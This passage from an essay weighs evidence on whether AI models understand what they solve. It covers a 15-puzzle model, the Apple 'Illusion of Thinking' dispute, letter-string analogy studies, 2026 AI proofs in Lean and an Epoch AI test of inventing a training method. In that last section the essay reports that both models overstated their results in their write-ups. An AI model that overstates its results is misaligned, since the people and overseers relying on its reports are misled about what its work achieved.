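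Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none. But every training solution passes through a board one move from solved, and only two such boards exist, so the model had very probably learned the right move from this board as the last step of a long solution. Its choice of move seems to depend on what came before as well as on where the tiles are, whereas someone who understands the puzzle knows that only the tiles' positions matter.

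The model didn't take the shortest path, either. One of its solutions took 88 moves, although no board needs more than 80.

Its understanding is patchy by the four tests. It adapts to boards it has never seen, provided they are well scrambled. But it doesn't detect when a board is unlike those it trained on, it needed a million examples, and it can't explain anything with its 17 tokens. People usually learn in the opposite order, starting with easy boards.

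Strange Loop Canon's *Epicycles All The Way Down* describes failures of this kind as learning a pattern without finding the rule that generates it. One of its examples is a study in which models learned to predict the orbits of planets by approximation, without learning the law of gravity. A footnote adds that the study shows only what the networks learned from ordinary next-token training, not what they could have represented. According to the essay, models do sometimes find the underlying rule if their data are varied enough.

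Bhatia's model was trained only on random boards, which left a predictable gap in its training data. Developers train large models on much more varied data and let them reason before they answer. Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix this failure, but the model might fail just as confidently on other kinds of boards missing from the data.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

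*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, tested how hard puzzles can get before language models fail to solve them. It used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing, that the researchers could make harder without changing the rules. Software checked every move, so they could see where a solution first went wrong.

Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles, and sometimes did worse, but they had a clear advantage on harder ones. Both kinds of model failed almost every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Are Getting Stumped by a Simple Children's Game* reports that accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi was below 80 per cent with seven discs and close to zero with eight. The models still failed at about the same point when the researchers put a correct method for the tower in the prompt.

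Occasional slips can't explain such a sudden drop. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255, about twice as many. If a model completes 127 moves 80 per cent of the time and is equally likely to slip at every move, it should complete 255 about 64 per cent of the time.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* objected that the full list of moves can be too long to write out. If each move takes about 10 tokens, 13 discs need about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. But eight discs need only about 2,550, so this objection explains failures with 13 or more discs but not the collapse at eight.

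The comment's stronger objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and the rules forbid certain combinations of people on either bank. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted every attempt as a failure. A model that correctly replied that the crossing was impossible would have scored zero, even though its answer would have shown that it could detect the limits of its method.

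*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the experiments without the impossible crossings. The models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs, but they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight discs. The collapse therefore came partly from a mistake in the test and partly from a real limit in the models.

It is less clear how that limit relates to understanding. The models can write a program that solves the tower, which seems better evidence of understanding than a list of moves, but the program appears in many textbooks, so they may have memorised it. A changed version of the puzzle would be a better test. If discs may move only between neighbouring pegs, moving three discs from one end to the other takes 26 moves instead of seven, and the textbook program makes illegal moves.

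Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, described a system that solved the tower with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It gave each move to fresh copies of a small model, which voted on it. The copies received the strategy in their prompts rather than having to discover it, but the models in Apple's experiment had also received a method and failed. They seem to have been unable to carry it out reliably over a long text. People who fully understand the tower would also lose their place in 255 moves.

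Soon after the Apple paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the result "intellectual whiplash".

Performance still drops sharply on other tasks. The Kempner Institute's *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* reports an experiment with number versions of Raven's matrices, the grids with a missing piece that are common in intelligence tests. Performance dropped steeply as the solver had to combine more complex relations. People have a similar limit. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues found that people interpreting graphs did no better than chance once five variables interacted.

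*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, rejects this kind of comparison on the grounds that nobody wants a general AI that fails to carry the one just because people sometimes do. Reliable arithmetic is a sensible demand to make of a tool, but it doesn't help with premise 4, because a pocket calculator meets that demand without understanding anything.

### The same altered problems for people and models

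The fairest way to compare people and models is to give both the same altered problems. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell did this with puzzles about strings of letters. If *abc* becomes *abd*, for example, then *ijk* should become *ijl*. A model may have read many such puzzles, so Lewis and Mitchell also wrote versions that used shuffled alphabets. If an alphabet begins g, t, m, p, a, and *gtm* becomes *gtp*, then *tmp* should become *tma*. People did almost as well with the shuffled alphabets as with the usual one, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell much further.

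This looks like shortcut learning, but Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the shuffled puzzles also test counting, because the solver has to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar list. A version of GPT-4 that could run code did well on them. If the reply is right, those models had identified the relation between the strings, and their errors came from counting through the shuffled alphabet.

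Mitchell and other colleagues later examined models' explanations as well as their answers in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). The puzzles were coloured grids that change according to a hidden rule. When models received the grids as text, some were as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied on surface features more often than people's did and captured the intended idea much less often. With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although many of their stated rules were still right. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their understanding with text and underestimate it with images.

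*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which people supplied the changes themselves. Participants read the results of team contests, such as canoe races, and judged how strong each athlete was. Other participants then suggested facts that might matter, such as that Kay had barely slept or that Avery was competing with a stomach virus. The first group judged the athletes again with these facts added.

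The researchers gave the same problems to a language model alone and to a system in which a language model writes a small program for each problem. The program lists the relevant factors, such as strength, effort and illness, defines how they affect one another, and calculates what the results imply. The combined system came much closer to people's judgments than the language model alone. But this experiment does assume a human mind as the standard, because it measured agreement with people. A model that reasoned about sick canoeists better than people do would also have scored badly.

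### The mathematics of 2026

Failures on children's puzzles are hard to reconcile with models' later results in mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, more than 370 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

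On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis implies that prime numbers never stray too far from the pattern we expect of them on average (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for formal proofs. Every step of a formal proof is checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

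The Lean code for the proof passed within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several checkers, some written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two other tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a trivial one that resembles it.

Many mathematicians were still unhappy. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, and that this one isn't. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, makes the practical argument that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so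 answers without explanations would be less useful than they sound.

These are good reasons to want a better proof, but they concern what its readers understand, while Premise 4 is about the solver. If a mathematician wrote a correct proof in a private shorthand, readers would understand it just as poorly.

A system might be able to produce such a proof without understanding it. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, compared that result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million chess positions a second, and few people would say it understood chess. Because Lean rejects every invalid step, a program could in principle find proofs in the same way, by trying every possibility.

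Trying every candidate is impossible for a long proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a shortened version of about 76,000 lines, which Luke Sernau posted on 25 November after working on it with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. If each line offered only two plausible choices, there would be 2^76,000 candidates, a number with nearly 23,000 digits. Finding such a proof therefore requires some way of picking out promising steps extremely well, as a good representation does for a human expert.

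Millions of good local choices, with Lean discarding the bad ones, could conceivably add up to a proof that no part of the system understood well enough to summarise. Alpöge's account of the work makes this less likely. He had an approach that worked in a simpler setting and found a comparable situation in number theory. Claude then worked out how to adapt the approach to that situation, which few people could have done.

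Alpöge supplied some of the understanding himself. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone. The problems were open, so the model couldn't have copied their solutions, and they were too varied for one trick to solve them all.

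The evidence is weaker for the other tests. A prover that works with Lean doesn't need to detect its own mistakes, because Lean finds them. Bhatia's model would also have looked better if software had rejected its illegal moves. But models can find faults in other people's arguments. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using several AI models had pointed out problems in it within about eight hours.

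These systems have shown the least ability in explaining their results. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, dated two days after the release, has 265 pages and rests on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. Two days is very little time, and Alpöge expects much simpler versions to follow. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. The written proof may be clear, but it doesn't explain why the Lean proof works.

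The mathematics that language models did in 2026 seems to require some of what we mean by understanding, particularly the ability to adapt methods to new problems. It doesn't show that the models could explain their proofs in a way that helps anyone else.

### A research method the models had not seen

Inventing a method is harder to score when no program can verify the result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise an AI training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent.

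Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This seems more damaging than the low scores, because recognising that a method hasn't worked is one of the four tests, and the experiments had given them the information to do so. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so we can't tell how much they could have invented without it.

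The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded and that most human researchers hadn't thought of either. To judge whether 15 per cent is poor, someone would have to give the same task and budget to researchers who didn't know the answer.

### What odd errors can show

Mitchell argues that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and that we lack adequate ways to measure it. She wants to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which can't be asked what they are thinking. Non-human mechanisms would make sense of the models' mixed record. If a person passes a hard mathematics examination, we can assume that they can play noughts and crosses, because these abilities go together in people, but they may not go together in a model.

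Tenenbaum gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which in December 2024 scored as well as the top 0.1 per cent of American school students in a hard mathematics contest but couldn't play noughts and crosses properly. A year later, GPT-5.2 got full marks in the same contest but less than 75 per cent in a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds.

Tenenbaum thinks that such models lack what animals start with, a model of the world that lets them predict the effects of their actions. A mouse learns to move around and handle objects with a brain about a thousandth the size of ours and without any text to learn from. People can look at a picture of stacked blocks and judge whether the stack will fall, or which colour of block will end up on the floor if someone bumps the table. A program that runs a rough physics simulation predicts these judgments well without any training on the task. In a 2025 study,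 models that could process images struggled to match people's judgments about stacks, although they could name the colours of the blocks.

This is the best argument that models are missing something, because it explains why they need so much data as well as why they fail. But the models in these examples are now a year or more old, and Tenenbaum concedes that people still write part of the code for the rival systems' world models. The argument also gives little support for contrasting understanding with optimisation. In Tenenbaum's account, optimising depends on understanding, because a mind uses its model of the world to estimate which actions will bring the most reward for the least cost.

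Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that odd errors are strong evidence that a system lacks intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so for many goals in many environments. There are too many goals and environments to combine into a single scale, so a system can be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. On their view, confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle only reveals a blind spot, though it would prove that a system had very little intelligence if intelligence were a single quantity.

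They also argue that some of these errors are more reasonable than they look. Researchers can make an image classifier fail by changing a picture in ways that people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features in such pictures that are invisible to us, and that these features help to predict what a picture shows. When they trained a new classifier on altered pictures with labels that looked wrong to people, it did far better than chance on ordinary pictures.

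The argument applies equally to successes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad abilities from a high score on one kind of task, so the Riemann proof doesn't show that Claude understands canoe races. The argument applies less well to errors within a system's own speciality. Bhatia's model specialised in the 15 puzzle, yet it failed on a board very similar to one it must have reached in nearly every solution it wrote.

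Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such lapses to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people are unintelligent. But someone who has learned about a line-length illusion can check with a ruler, even though the lines still look unequal. This suggests telling a solver about its blind spot to see whether it starts to check its moves. Researchers can't do this with Bhatia's model, whose language has only 17 tokens, but they can tell a large language model that it tends to fail on easy boards and give it a program that tests each move.
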